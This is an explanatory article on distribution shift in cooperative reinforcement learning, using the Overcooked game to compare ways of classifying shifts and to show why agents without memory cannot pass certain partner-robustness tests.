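# Categories of Distribution Shift and Robustness Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents

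## Background: agents, partners and the limits of average reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. It has produced programs that play Go and StarCraft against human experts, and researchers use it to build programs that work with people on a shared task. Programs trained this way usually do well under conditions close to those they trained in. Robustness is how well they perform when the conditions change, and robustness testing is the search for conditions under which they fail.

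An agent that shares a task with a partner can fail because its environment is unfamiliar or because the partner behaves in an unfamiliar way. Sometimes a single observation of the partner is not enough to choose a good action, and the agent needs some record of what the partner did earlier.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes and, if it has memory, what it observed before. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. Because most tasks involve chance, the aim is to raise the average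 total. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as maximising the expected sum of rewards.

A reinforcement learning agent has to try actions and see what reward they earn, and the reward may arrive many steps after the action that made it possible. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, contrasts this with supervised learning, where a teacher supplies example situations with the correct answers. Because the agent learns from its own actions, it learns mostly about the states those actions lead to. Once its policy has found a good way to earn reward, training gives it little reason to explore anything else. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote a suite of tests for agents that work with people, and in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* they suspected that this limited exploration explains much of the fragility they saw.

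With two players, the next state depends on both actions. In a cooperative task both players also receive the same reward. The partner is the other player, human or artificial, whom the agent does not control. If the agent follows policy π and the partner follows policy ρ, their expected score is

S(π, ρ) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ and bₜ are the two players' actions, R is the shared reward, the sum runs over the steps of the episode, and E denotes the average over everything random. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, use this form with slightly different symbols. The score belongs to the pair. A policy that is excellent with one partner can be poor with another, and the designer of an agent for human use does not know ρ in advance.

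### Overcooked

Most of the work on this problem uses one small game, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, and Zhang and colleagues report that over 700 papers use Overcooked to study coordination with new partners.

Two cooks share a kitchen on a grid. They place three onions in a pot, leave the soup to cook for 20 time steps, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns both cooks 20 points, and nothing else earns points. At every step, each cook chooses one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or "interact", which can take an onion from a dispenser, put it in a pot or set it down on a counter, depending on the tile in front of the cook. The dispensers never run out of onions or dishes.

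The difficulty is in sharing the work. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a rule that if both cooks try to enter the same square, neither moves. Cooks can also waste effort by duplicating a task. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) gives the example of two players who each fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking.

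The five original kitchens, or layouts, pose different difficulties. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks can easily collide. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the efficient method is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it. Raw scores from different papers are not directly comparable because details such as the type of soup and the length of a game vary. The cooks in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) make tomato soup. Carroll and colleagues scored games of 400 steps, while the people in the user study by Zhang and colleagues played for 200.

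### Training partners and distribution shift

The simplest way to give an agent a practice partner is self-play, in which the agent plays repeated games with a copy of itself. This works very well in competitive games, and Carroll and colleagues used two small game trees to explain why cooperation is different. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the worst and picks a move that guarantees it at least 3 points. A mistake by the human opponent can then only help the agent, which gets 7. In the cooperative tree, a mistake by the human hurts the whole team. The agent aims for an outcome worth 8, which requires the human to make the matching move, but the human makes the other move and both get 1.

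A self-play agent that meets a person has undergone a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it now meets. A driver's habits can fail in the same way when conditions change. Someone who learned on dry roads, in a town where everyone gives way at junctions, skids when they brake just as hard on ice and crashes when they trust other drivers to give way in a city where nobody does.

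Carroll and colleagues observed this in Overcooked. In a layout with two pots, self-play agents had learned to use only the top one. The human partner would start filling the bottom pot while the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents had learned to travel in one direction for each part of the job, and they kept colliding with human partners until the human gave way.

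The usual remedy is to train the agent with a human model, a program that stands in for a human partner. The simplest way to build one is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy recorded human actions. Carroll and colleagues recorded around 16 games between pairs of people in each layout, split the recordings in two, and trained a separate clone on each half. They trained the agent with one clone and used the other in place of a human at test time. Agents trained this way did far better with the second clone than self-play agents did. In a study with 60 human participants, they also did better overall, but by a smaller margin. They beat the agents trained without human data in three of the five layouts and roughly matched the best of those agents in the other two.

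Clones also suffer from distribution shift. A clone acts like a person only in situations similar to those in the recordings. Knott and colleagues point out that its errors compound when it drifts away from those situations. An agent that trains with it there is practising with a partner unlike any human. The 2019 clones sometimes got stuck repeating an action that had no effect, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position.

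Carroll and colleagues also raised another possible explanation for the clone's success. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so it takes the agent through a wider range of states, and that variety may have helped the agent more than any resemblance to a human. They thought this unlikely. Agents trained with a population of other agents should have gained some robustness too, yet they did as badly with the clone as self-play agents did, and a planning program that can compute a sensible move from any state showed the same broad pattern. Both checks are indirect, since neither widens the range of states while keeping the partner the same. Average scores could not settle whether the self-play agents failed because of unfamiliar states or unfamiliar partners.

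### Why average reward misses rare failures

The standard way to evaluate an agent is to let it play many games and report the average reward. Suppose an agent faces 200 equally common situations, one per game, and handles 199 of them perfectly but scores nothing in the last. Its average is 99.5 percent of the maximum. If a perfect game of Overcooked means ten soups, or 200 points, the average falls to 199, a loss of one-twentieth of a soup per game. Ordinary variation between games will usually hide a difference that small.

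The evaluator may never see the failure. In a run of 100 games, the chance that the bad situation never comes up is (199/200)¹⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. If users later play 10,000 games, they will encounter it about 50 times.

Averages can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a second agent has no such blind spot but is slightly slower, and serves one fewer soup in every ten games. It averages 198 points, so it ranks below the agent that fails completely in one game out of 200. Whether that ranking is wrong depends on how much harm a complete failure does. In a cooking game it does very little, but a robot that freezes in a doorway during a fire could do a great deal, and the average would be the same in both cases.

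Researchers often report a validation reward, the average reward an agent earns with a fixed set of partners held out from training. This shows whether the agent has overfitted to its training partners, but because it is an average, rare failures still have little effect on it. Knott and colleagues tried testing agents with people, but in preliminary experiments human behaviour varied so much that they would have needed huge samples to measure robustness. They instead adopted a practice from software engineering, in which a programmer writes down an awkward input and the output it should give, then checks the program on that case.

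Even with unlimited games, nobody could measure beforehand an agent's average reward over the situations it will meet in use, because people respond to the agent. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents carry soup to the serving area by one fixed route even when a person stood in the way, and the people learned to stand somewhere else. Recordings of two humans playing together contain no such sidestepping, so games with the agent pass through states that the recordings lack. People's adjustments can raise the agent's score, and Carroll and colleagues guessed that this explains why self-play did less badly with real people than with the clone, which could not adapt. The adjustments could just as easily expose a weakness, since a person who finds that the agent does most of the work may stop helping, and the agent then has a kind of partner that it never had in training.

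### Three failures and two kinds of network

Three situations from the tests of Knott and colleagues make these problems concrete.

- **Stray objects on the counters.** Someone has left dishes or onions lying about. They make no difference to what the agent should do next, and it should play on as normal. Knott and colleagues found that trained policies could fail here, and they noticed the same weakness in the 2019 agents.
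- **A partner who insists on delivering the soup it holds.** The partner is walking towards the serving area and will not change course. The agent is in the way and should move.
- **A partner who has stopped playing.** The person has left the keyboard, and the cook stands still. The agent should take over the partner's share of the work, including any soup that the partner would have delivered.

The stationary partner poses a problem that the other two situations do not, because the kitchen looks the same whether the partner has stood beside a pot for a moment or a minute. Whether an agent can respond differently in these cases depends on the neural network that computes its policy. A feedforward network's output depends only on its current input, so the same view of the kitchen produces the same action probabilities however long the partner has been standing there. A recurrent network carries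 an internal state, called the hidden state, from one step to the next and updates it with each observation, so its output can differ after one motionless step and after sixty. Murphy also describes a compromise, which is to give the network the last few observations together. The network can then respond to a short pause, but it has no access to earlier observations.

Memory can help an agent in Overcooked even though both players see the whole kitchen, because the agent can't see its partner's policy and can only infer it from what the partner does over time. Carroll and colleagues trained agents with feedforward networks. Knott and colleagues used recurrent networks throughout, so that an agent trained with many human models could work out during a game which type of partner it had. A recurrent network makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, if every partner in training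 keeps moving, the agent has no chance to learn what it means when a partner stands still for a long time.

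## How the shifts are classified

In 2021, Knott and colleagues looked for edge cases, or awkward inputs, in the states of the game and in the partner's policy. Their scheme has separate categories for stray dishes on the counters, a partner who insists on delivering its soup, and a partner who has stopped playing. A 2026 taxonomy starts from the steps that produce an agent's experience. It has no category for partners, but a short derivation connects it to the earlier scheme.

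### Tests of states and tests of partners

Knott and colleagues classify each test by imagining the partner swapped for a different one. The test measures state robustness if the definition of success would stay about the same, and robustness to partners if it would change. They divide the partner tests again by whether the agent needs to know what happened earlier to tell what type of partner it has. These tests measure agent robustness if the agent doesn't need this history, and agent robustness with memory if it does.

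In one of Knott and colleagues' state tests, a pot needs an onion, the partner is already holding a dish, and the agent is in the best position to fetch the onion. Fetching it is right however the partner plays, but only because the partner has the dish. If the partner's hands were empty, the team would need both a dish and an onion, and which one the agent should fetch would depend on the partner's habits. They give this second case as an example of an ambiguous situation, and they left such situations out of the suite.

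The definition of agent robustness appears to contradict itself. Success in a partner test depends on the type of partner, yet the tests that need no history are described as ones where the expected behaviour is "robust to multiple partner types". If one response suits several types, swapping one of those types for another does not change what counts as success, so by the original rule the test should count as a test of states.

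The two statements fit together if "multiple" means fewer than all. Let Θ be the set of partner types that the author of a test has in mind, and let c(s, θ) be the right response in state s with a partner of type θ. The three categories then become:

- **State robustness:** c(s, θ) is about the same for every type in Θ.
- **Agent robustness:** c(s, θ) varies across Θ, but it is the same for every type that the current state leaves plausible.
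- **Agent robustness with memory:** the current state leaves several types plausible, they call for different responses, and only the partner's earlier behaviour can narrow them down.

This reading removes the contradiction, but it makes the category depend on the author's choice of Θ. In one of the agent robustness tests, both cooks hold the same kind of object and the partner is closer to where the team needs it. The agent is supposed to put its own object down on a counter, which is right with any partner who is about to use theirs. But if the partner has left the keyboard, the agent should keep its object and use it. A single look at the kitchen may not show which kind of partner the agent has, so the test belongs in the memoryless category only if the author leaves idle partners out of Θ, even though the same suite has a test for them elsewhere.

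The boundary is also loose in practice. Memory would help an ideal player in the memory tests, but an agent can often pass them without it. To check the suite, Knott and colleagues ran a hand-designed planner, which they call a Theory of Mind agent because it can reason about what its partner is doing. It keeps no record of the game, except to track whether it is stuck, in which case it eventually makes random moves. They expected it to do well on the other tests and badly on the memory tests. It scored 86 percent on state robustness and 95 percent on agent robustness, but also 75 percent on agent robustness with memory. This is likely because a planner that always picks the most useful open task will take over an idle partner's work without detecting that the partner is idle.

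### Five components and three regimes

*A Unified Causal-Origin Taxonomy of Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) classifies a shift by the part of the process in which it begins. The idea comes from supervised learning, where the probability of seeing an input x with a label y is the product of p(x), the probability of the input, and p(y | x), the probability of the label given that input. A program that labels photographs can fail because it receives different photographs, a change in p(x), or because the correct labels for the same photographs have changed, a change in p(y | x).

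A step of reinforcement learning has more parts: the state s, the agent's observation o, its action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. The probability of the whole step is

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

If the left-hand side changes, at least one factor on the right must have changed. The factors correspond to the taxonomy's five components, shown here with kitchen examples.

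| Component | Factor | Example of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | p(s) at the start of an episode | Dishes already lie on the counters when the game begins |
| Observation | p(o \| s) | The agent's picture of the kitchen arrives displaced by one square |
| Policy implementation | p(a \| s, o) | The same trained network runs on a chip with lower numerical precision |
| Transition dynamics | p(s′ \| s, a) | Soup takes 40 time steps to cook instead of 20 |
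| Reward | p(r \| s, a, s′) | Every onion used now costs the team a point |

The third factor includes s as well as o, although an agent can act only on what it has observed. For a feedforward network that sees only o, the factor reduces to p(a | o). With a recurrent network, the action also depends on the hidden state. Earlier events affect both the hidden state and the current state of the kitchen, so knowing s can help predict the action even when o is known.

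Only the initial state counts as a component, because later states depend on the other factors. An agent that improves its policy will visit different states and earn different rewards even if the kitchen has not changed. Wibowo and colleagues class such differences as effects of a shift or of learning, not as sources of shift. The states that Knott and colleagues call unfamiliar can therefore come from more than one component. For example, stray dishes may be there when the game starts, or a careless partner may leave them there halfway through.

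Policy implementation is a deliberately narrow component. Wibowo and colleagues write the policy with two subscripts, one for the agent's learned parameters and one for the implementation that turns them into actions. Running the network at lower precision changes the implementation, and the rounding can change which action the agent chooses when two actions have nearly equal scores. Learning changes the parameters, which the taxonomy does not count as a shift.

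The paper does not count policy updates as shifts, because learning is how an agent responds to a shift. It proposes measures of that response, such as how far performance falls after a change and how long it takes to recover. If every update counted as a shift, an agent recovering from one shift would produce another at each update, and ordinary training in an unchanging kitchen would be a series of shifts. An earlier version of the paper did class policy updates as shifts internal to the agent.

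The taxonomy also records when the change happens, and it distinguishes three regimes:

- **Between training and evaluation.** The experimenter trains the agent, stops updating its parameters and tests it under new conditions. The usual name is out-of-distribution generalisation. Training a robot at one body mass and testing it at another is an example.
- **During interaction.** The conditions change while the agent is still learning, and it has to adapt as it goes. The usual name is non-stationary adaptation.
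- **Both.** In one study that Wibowo and colleagues classify this way, researchers trained policies in simulation and then moved them to a real pendulum with an extra weight. They tested the policies first as they were, then after more training on the new system.

An agent with memory can adapt without any change to its parameters. Wibowo and colleagues place the recurrent agent RL² in the first regime because its parameters stay fixed while it uses its hidden state to learn an unfamiliar maze over several attempts. The tests of Knott and colleagues fall in the same regime. Even if a recurrent agent identifies what sort of partner it has halfway through a game and adapts, its training has already finished.

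An experimenter can use the taxonomy to decide which component to alter and what to keep fixed. This is useful because the ranking of learning methods in the paper's experiments depended on which component had changed. However, the taxonomy does not provide a way to identify which component has changed when a deployed system starts failing. Wibowo and colleagues leave that problem for later work and note that it may be unsolvable in some cases, because two changes can cancel each other out in the data. In a symmetrical kitchen, for example, starting the agent on the right instead of the left and mirroring its view would leave its first observation unchanged.

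### A new partner as new dynamics

The factorisation can account for a partner, even though a partner is not one of the five components. The rules of the kitchen give the probability T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) of moving from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a₁ and the partner takes action a₂. Suppose the partner has no memory and chooses a₂ in state s with probability π₂(a₂ | s). Both cooks choose at the same time, so the partner's choice does not depend on a₁.

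For any particular a₂, the chance that the partner chooses it and the kitchen then moves to s′ is π₂(a₂ | s) times T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂). Adding up over everything the partner might do gives

p′(s′ | s, a₁) = Σₐ₂ π₂(a₂ | s) T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

The partner's action does not appear in p′, which contains only the current state, the agent's own action and the next state. It therefore has the same form as the transition factor in the taxonomy. For an agent that plays with this partner, p′ is the transition dynamics. A new partner changes π₂, which can change p′ even though T stays the same.

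Knott and colleagues rely on this in training. Once they fix the partner's policy, they can treat the partner as part of the environment and use ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. Wibowo and colleagues write the same kind of sum for groups of agents that learn at the same time. For any one agent, they class a change in its teammates' policies as external, because the agent cannot control it and observes it only as a change in the results of its own actions. An outside observer would say the physical environment had stayed the same.

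Consider a partner who stands in a doorway while the agent tries to walk through. If the partner steps aside, the agent gets through. If not, both stay where they are. The partner in training steps aside with probability 0.9, so

p′(through | s, forward) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

A new partner steps aside with probability 0.1, which gives

p′(through | s, forward) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

The ones and zeros come from the kitchen's rules and are the same in both lines. The agent would face the same two probabilities with an automatic gate that opened nine times in ten when new and once in ten after its motor wore out.

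The change of partner can reverse the best decision. If the partner decides independently at each step whether to move aside, the agent needs an average of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 attempts with the old partner and 1/0.1 = 10 with the new one. If another route takes four steps, the doorway is better with the old partner and the other route is better with the new one. The two routes are equally good when the partner moves aside with probability 1/4, since the agent then needs four attempts on average. An agent trained only with the old partner has learned to keep trying the doorway.

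Knott and colleagues would classify a stubborn partner as a matter of robustness to partners, because the right response changes with the partner. Wibowo and colleagues would classify it as a shift in transition dynamics. A change of partner can be described as a shift in dynamics, but many shifts in dynamics, such as a stove that heats more slowly, have nothing to do with a partner. The scheme of Knott and colleagues has no category for the slow stove. The five-component taxonomy does, but it gives the stove and the stubborn partner the same label. The difference between them matters to a designer because an agent might persuade a partner to move, or learn to take over the partner's work, but it can do neither with a stove.

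A new partner can also change the reward function, depending on the task. In Overcooked, the transition from s to s′ shows whether a soup was served, so the same transition earns the same reward with any partner. If a task also subtracted the energy each player used from the team's reward, a partner who used less energy could change the average reward for the same transition. The new partner would then change two components at once, the transition function and the reward function.

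A single unit test can also alter more than one component. Knott and colleagues place the cooks and objects by hand before each test begins, and a partner test also adds a partner with unusual behaviour. In the later taxonomy, such a test can combine a shift in the initial state with a shift in dynamics. A failure alone doesn't show which shift the agent could not handle.

### Partners with memory

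In the derivation, the partner's choice depended only on the current state. Suppose instead that the partner blocks the doorway on the agent's first three attempts and steps aside on the fourth. The kitchen looks the same before each attempt, but the probability of getting through is 0 on the first three and 1 on the fourth.

No single value of p′(through | s, forward) describes this partner. An average doesn't work either, because it depends on the agent's policy, and transition dynamics are supposed to give the result of an action regardless of how the agent chose it. The average is 0.25 for an agent that always persists, since it gets through on one attempt in four, but 0 for an agent that gives up after two attempts, since it never gets through.

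The form can be saved by counting the partner's memory as part of the state. Let m be what the partner remembers, which in this example is the number of attempts so far. The partner now chooses with probability π₂(a₂ | s, m), and after each step it updates its memory by some rule f. The dynamics become

p′(s′, m′ | s, m, a₁) = Σₐ₂ π₂(a₂ | s, m) T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) [m′ = f(m, s, a₁, a₂)]

where the square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. With m = 3, the agent gets through for certain. With m = 0, it certainly does not.

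The drawback of this repair is that the agent can see s but not m. A task in which part of the state is hidden is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Knott and colleagues arrive at the same kind of task by treating the other players' policies as a hidden part of the state.

Adding m to the state also changes which component some shifts belong to. If the partner starts a new game with two attempts already counted from the last one, the initial state has changed but the partner's policy has not. If the partner now waits for six attempts instead of three, the dynamics have changed.

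The claim that a task "requires memory" can therefore be about the agent or about the partner. An agent may need memory to recognise its partner even if the partner has none. Suppose the agent knows that its partner steps aside with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and thinks the two equally likely at the start. After one refusal, the probability that it has the stubborn partner, who steps aside with probability 0.1, is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 percent. After two it is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or almost 99 percent. The partner's policy stays the same throughout, and only the agent's belief about it changes. A feedforward agent, which has no memory, is just as likely to walk at the doorway after a refusal as before it.

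An agent can know that the partner gives way on the fourth attempt and still need to count the attempts, because the right action depends on the current count. But a partner's memory doesn't always require the agent to have memory too. If the partner put an onion on the counter after each refusal, an agent with no memory could count the onions.

The memory category of Knott and colleagues tests whether an agent can recognize how its partner is behaving. In one test the partner stands still, and in the other it takes random actions. In both, the agent should take over the partner's work. Neither partner needs memory or reacts to the agent. People do react, as the players in Cramped Room did when they learned to keep out of the agent's way, so an agent could pass both tests and still do badly with a person who is learning its habits.

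### Other lists of shifts

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for algorithms meant to withstand changed conditions, sorts shifts into six sources. Four are changes to the dynamics, the observations, the actions, and the reward or safety cost. The other two are latency (delays in sensing and acting) and semantic shift (changes to the appearance of a scene or to task-relevant features, such as the position of a goal). The list does not include shifts caused by a partner.

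An action shift occurs when the command that reaches the machine differs from the one the agent gave. The agent commands a, and a faulty motor carries out some other action ã with probability A(ã | s, a). Adding up over everything the motor might do gives

p′(s′ | s, a) = Σã A(ã | s, a) P(s′ | s, ã)

where P is the dynamics of the working machine. This is almost the same sum as for the partner, with the motor in the partner's place. In the five-component taxonomy, the faulty motor and the stubborn partner can both become changes in transition dynamics. Chen and colleagues keep the motor separate, which helps an engineer who wants to know what to repair. A partner would have to go under their dynamics source, beside wind and external pushes. That might do for a stranger who bumps into a robot. It suits a fellow cook badly, because a gust of wind has no share of the work for the agent to take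 over.

Latency causes the same difficulty as a partner with memory. If each command takes effect two steps late, what happens next depends on an earlier command that the machine's current state does not contain. As with the partner, the solution is to add the missing information to the state, in this case the commands still waiting to take effect. Unlike a partner's memory, these commands came from the agent itself, so it can recover them if it keeps a record. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that latency and semantic shifts do not fit neatly into a single component of the process.

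Researchers classify semantic shifts differently because they disagree about what the state includes. Chen and colleagues treat a change of colour or lighting mainly as a change in what the agent observes. Wibowo and colleagues assign a study with new background colours to the initial state, because the scene changed but the way of observing it did not. Both choices are defensible, and they depend on whether a wall's colour is part of the state or only part of how the state is observed. The same question applies to a wall's position. A new floor plan is a new initial state if the state includes the plan. If the agent's state description leaves out the walls, the new plan appears as a change in dynamics, because a step that used to succeed is now blocked. Knott and colleagues trained each agent for a single kitchen and suggested that robustness to states would also require varied layouts.

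Each test in the library also specifies whether the change is random, fixed in advance or chosen to work against the agent, how large it is, and whether it varies over time. The other schemes leave these choices to the experimenter. Size also matters when the change is in a partner's behavior. If a partner normally clears the doorway with probability 0.9, a drop to 0.85 and a drop to 0.1 both count as shifts in dynamics, but only the drop to 0.1 calls for a different route.

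Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proposed sorting disturbances by the elements of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The elements they used are the possible states, the possible actions, the transition probabilities, the reward and the distribution of starting states. They applied the scheme to a warehouse vehicle and listed seven hazards, including a changed layout, an unusual starting position and noisy sensors. They linked each hazard to one or two elements, and the two hazards that involve other agents, workers and other robots, were each linked to two.

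Haider and colleagues call this mapping straightforward, but seven hazards in one warehouse are weak evidence for a general claim. Their scheme also has no element for what the agent observes, so noisy sensors have to go under one of the five elements even though they don't change the warehouse itself. *AdaRL*, also published in 2021, is a method for moving an agent between environments. It describes the differences between them with separate sets of numbers for the observations, the reward and the dynamics. Those numbers stay constant within each environment, so a partner who changes in the middle of a game would count as a change of environment.

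The older scheme can describe a change that adds a new kind of state or action, which the five-component taxonomy handles poorly. It can do so because Haider and colleagues list the sets of states and actions as elements. The factorisation compares probabilities before and after a change, and it assumes that the same variables are there both times. A third cook adds a position, a pair of hands and a set of actions that had no probabilities before the change. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), a theoretical paper about agents that cope with changed environments, names a change in the set of variables as one kind of shift that does not fit naturally into a description based on altered mechanisms.

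The same paper names selection bias as another, and the recordings that Knott and colleagues used to build human models for their four new kitchens may contain a case of it. After collecting games between pairs of people, they discarded those with poor scores, using rules meant to detect whether both players were engaged. This makes sense for copying people who are trying to cook, but it can also remove the idle and distracted players whom an agent will meet in use. Such a player is then an unfamiliar partner to an agent trained with the resulting models, although the people and the kitchen have not changed. The schemes can classify the difference as a new partner or as new dynamics once it reaches the agent, but they have no category for its origin in the choice of recordings.

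## What an agent without memory can be tested on

A feedforward agent cannot reliably pass some robustness tests, however well it is trained. An evaluator who uses such a test needs to know whether a failure comes from the training or from the choice of network.

### Identical observations

Let h₁ be a game in which the partner has just stopped beside the pot, and h₂ one in which it has stood there for a minute. Both end in the same observation o, which is all that a feedforward policy π can use, so for every action a,

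π(a | h₁) = π(a | h₂) = π(a | o)

Suppose the agent should leave the soup to the partner after h₁ and take it over after h₂. If the agent takes over with probability q after either history, it is right with probability 1 − q after h₁ and q after h₂, which add up to 1 for any q. Training can change q, but raising one of these probabilities lowers the other. A test of whether the agent can tell the two histories apart therefore measures its architecture (the type of network), not its training.

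The argument applies only when identical network inputs require different responses. Two kitchens that look the same on screen may be different inputs if the network also receives the partner's last action or the number of steps left. In the state robustness and agent robustness categories, the current state is enough to determine the right response, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

### When to take over the soup

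The following example is invented, except for how often the partner pauses. Knott and colleagues fitted their planner to recorded human games, and the fitted versions paused on 60 percent of steps on average. People often pause because they cannot think and press keys fast enough to move at every step.

The agent can deliver a finished soup itself or leave it for its partner. The partner is away from the keyboard with probability 0.05. An active partner pauses on each step with probability 0.6, independently of other steps. Leaving the soup is worth 20 points if the partner is active and 0 if it is away. Delivering it is worth 12 points either way, because the agent has to abandon other work.

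An agent without memory can't tell how long the partner has been still. For this agent, leaving the soup is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19 on average, so it should always leave it. An agent with memory can count the still steps. After n of them, Bayes' rule gives

P(away | n still steps) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6ⁿ)

| Still steps | Chance the partner is away | Value of leaving the soup | Value of taking over |
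|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19.0 | 12 |
| 3 | 20% | 16.1 | 12 |
| 4 | 29% | 14.2 | 12 |
| 5 | 40% | 11.9 | 12 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.1 | 12 |

Taking over becomes slightly better than waiting at the fifth still step. Real pauses probably come in runs, and the planner has a separate setting for stopping to think after it finishes a subtask. If pauses do come in runs, five still steps are weaker evidence of absence, and the agent should wait longer.

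The best feedforward agent in this example never takes over, so it fails every test with an idle partner. Training it to score higher on these tests would lower its average reward.

Memory also adds little to the average reward. An agent that knew from the start whether its partner was away would earn 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 12 = 19.6 points, only 0.6 more than the agent that always leaves the soup. Training for average reward may therefore give a recurrent agent little incentive to learn to recognise an idle partner, even though failing to do so leaves the soup undelivered in one game out of 20.

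### Paired tests

A pass does not prove that an agent has memory. An agent without memory could take over at random on 5 percent of steps. If the partner stands still for 30 steps and taking over at any point counts as a pass, this agent passes with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. It would interrupt an active partner just as often, but a test with only an idle partner can't reveal this.

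An agent that always took over could pass both of Knott and colleagues' memory tests without remembering anything, because taking over is the correct response in each. The memoryless planner did score well on them.

A better test is a pair of situations with the same final observation, different histories and opposite correct responses. In the kitchen, both histories end with the partner standing beside the pot. In one it has been there throughout, and in the other it has been working and has only just stopped. The pot, the counters and the agent's position must also match at the end. To arrange this, the designer can start the idle history with objects already where the active partner would leave them.

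The evaluator then compares how often the agent takes over in the two cases:

D = P(take over | partner idle) − P(take over | partner active)

D is zero for any feedforward policy, because both probabilities equal q. The agent that acts at random scores 79 percent with the idle partner and 21 percent with the active one, so it averages 50 percent, as every feedforward policy must. Knott and colleagues ran each test 50 times. With that many runs on each side of a pair, the two measured rates can still easily differ by up to about 20 percentage points by chance.

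The observations must also stay matched while the agent responds. If the active partner starts moving again during those 30 steps, a feedforward agent can react to the movement. The designer can keep both partners still, but if the active partner stands still for long enough, it begins to look absent and taking over becomes reasonable. The time limit should therefore be short, or the test should score only the agent's first decision.

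A value of D clearly above zero shows that the agent uses the past, but not which part of it. The agent may have worked out that its partner is away, or it may be responding to something else that differs between the histories. Varying the histories helps separate these explanations. A suite also needs to test different uses of memory. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) warns that an architecture suited to remembering the properties of objects might struggle to remember sequences, and that narrow tests often miss such limits.

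### The best policy without memory

Acting randomly can be the best policy for an agent without memory. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves this with a task that has two states and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the task to the other state, while the other gives a reward of −R and leaves the state unchanged. The action that gives R differs between the states, but the agent receives the same observation in both.

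The table gives the total reward when R = 1 and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as one received a step earlier.

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and always chooses correctly | 10 |
| No memory, always the same action | −8 at best |
| No memory, chooses by coin flip | 0 on average |
| Alternates between the two actions | 8 at worst |

A policy that always chooses the same action succeeds at most once, then reaches the state where that action is wrong and stays there. A policy that flips a coin is right half the time. A policy that alternates between the actions makes at most one mistake and is right from then on, but the agent has to remember which action comes next. The performance gaps between these policies grow in proportion to R, so confusing just two states can reduce performance by an arbitrarily large amount. Singh and colleagues concluded that there is no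 general reason to expect performance to decline gracefully when part of the state is hidden.

If an evaluator makes a feedforward agent always take its most probable action, a policy that relied on chance becomes deterministic and can get stuck. In this example, the total would fall from 0 to −8 or lower.

*Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But it also reports that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable tasks. Williams and Singh note in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that methods that use memory to estimate the hidden state notoriously require a lot of computation. A feedforward agent may therefore be a reasonable choice even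 for a task that ideally calls for memory.

### Memory in unfamiliar environments

An agent can need memory even when it sees the full state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) demonstrates this with a game where an agent must name the item of clothing in a picture. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right. The picture determines the answer, so an agent that knew the correct labels would need no memory.

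The trained agent either named a new picture correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Two simple variants performed as well as the trained agent on the training pictures and better on new ones. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely.

Ghosh and colleagues explain the result by treating the correct rule for labelling pictures as a hidden part of the state. The agent has seen only a limited number of pictures, and several rules fit them all. A wrong guess eliminates some of these rules, but only an agent with memory can use that information. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting task an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

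Suppose a picture is a shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1. An agent with memory guesses "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat", which takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 guesses on average. An agent that always guesses "shirt" never finishes when the picture is a coat. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the best memoryless agent chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. Here it guesses "shirt" 75 percent of the time and "coat" 25 percent, which takes 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 guesses on average.

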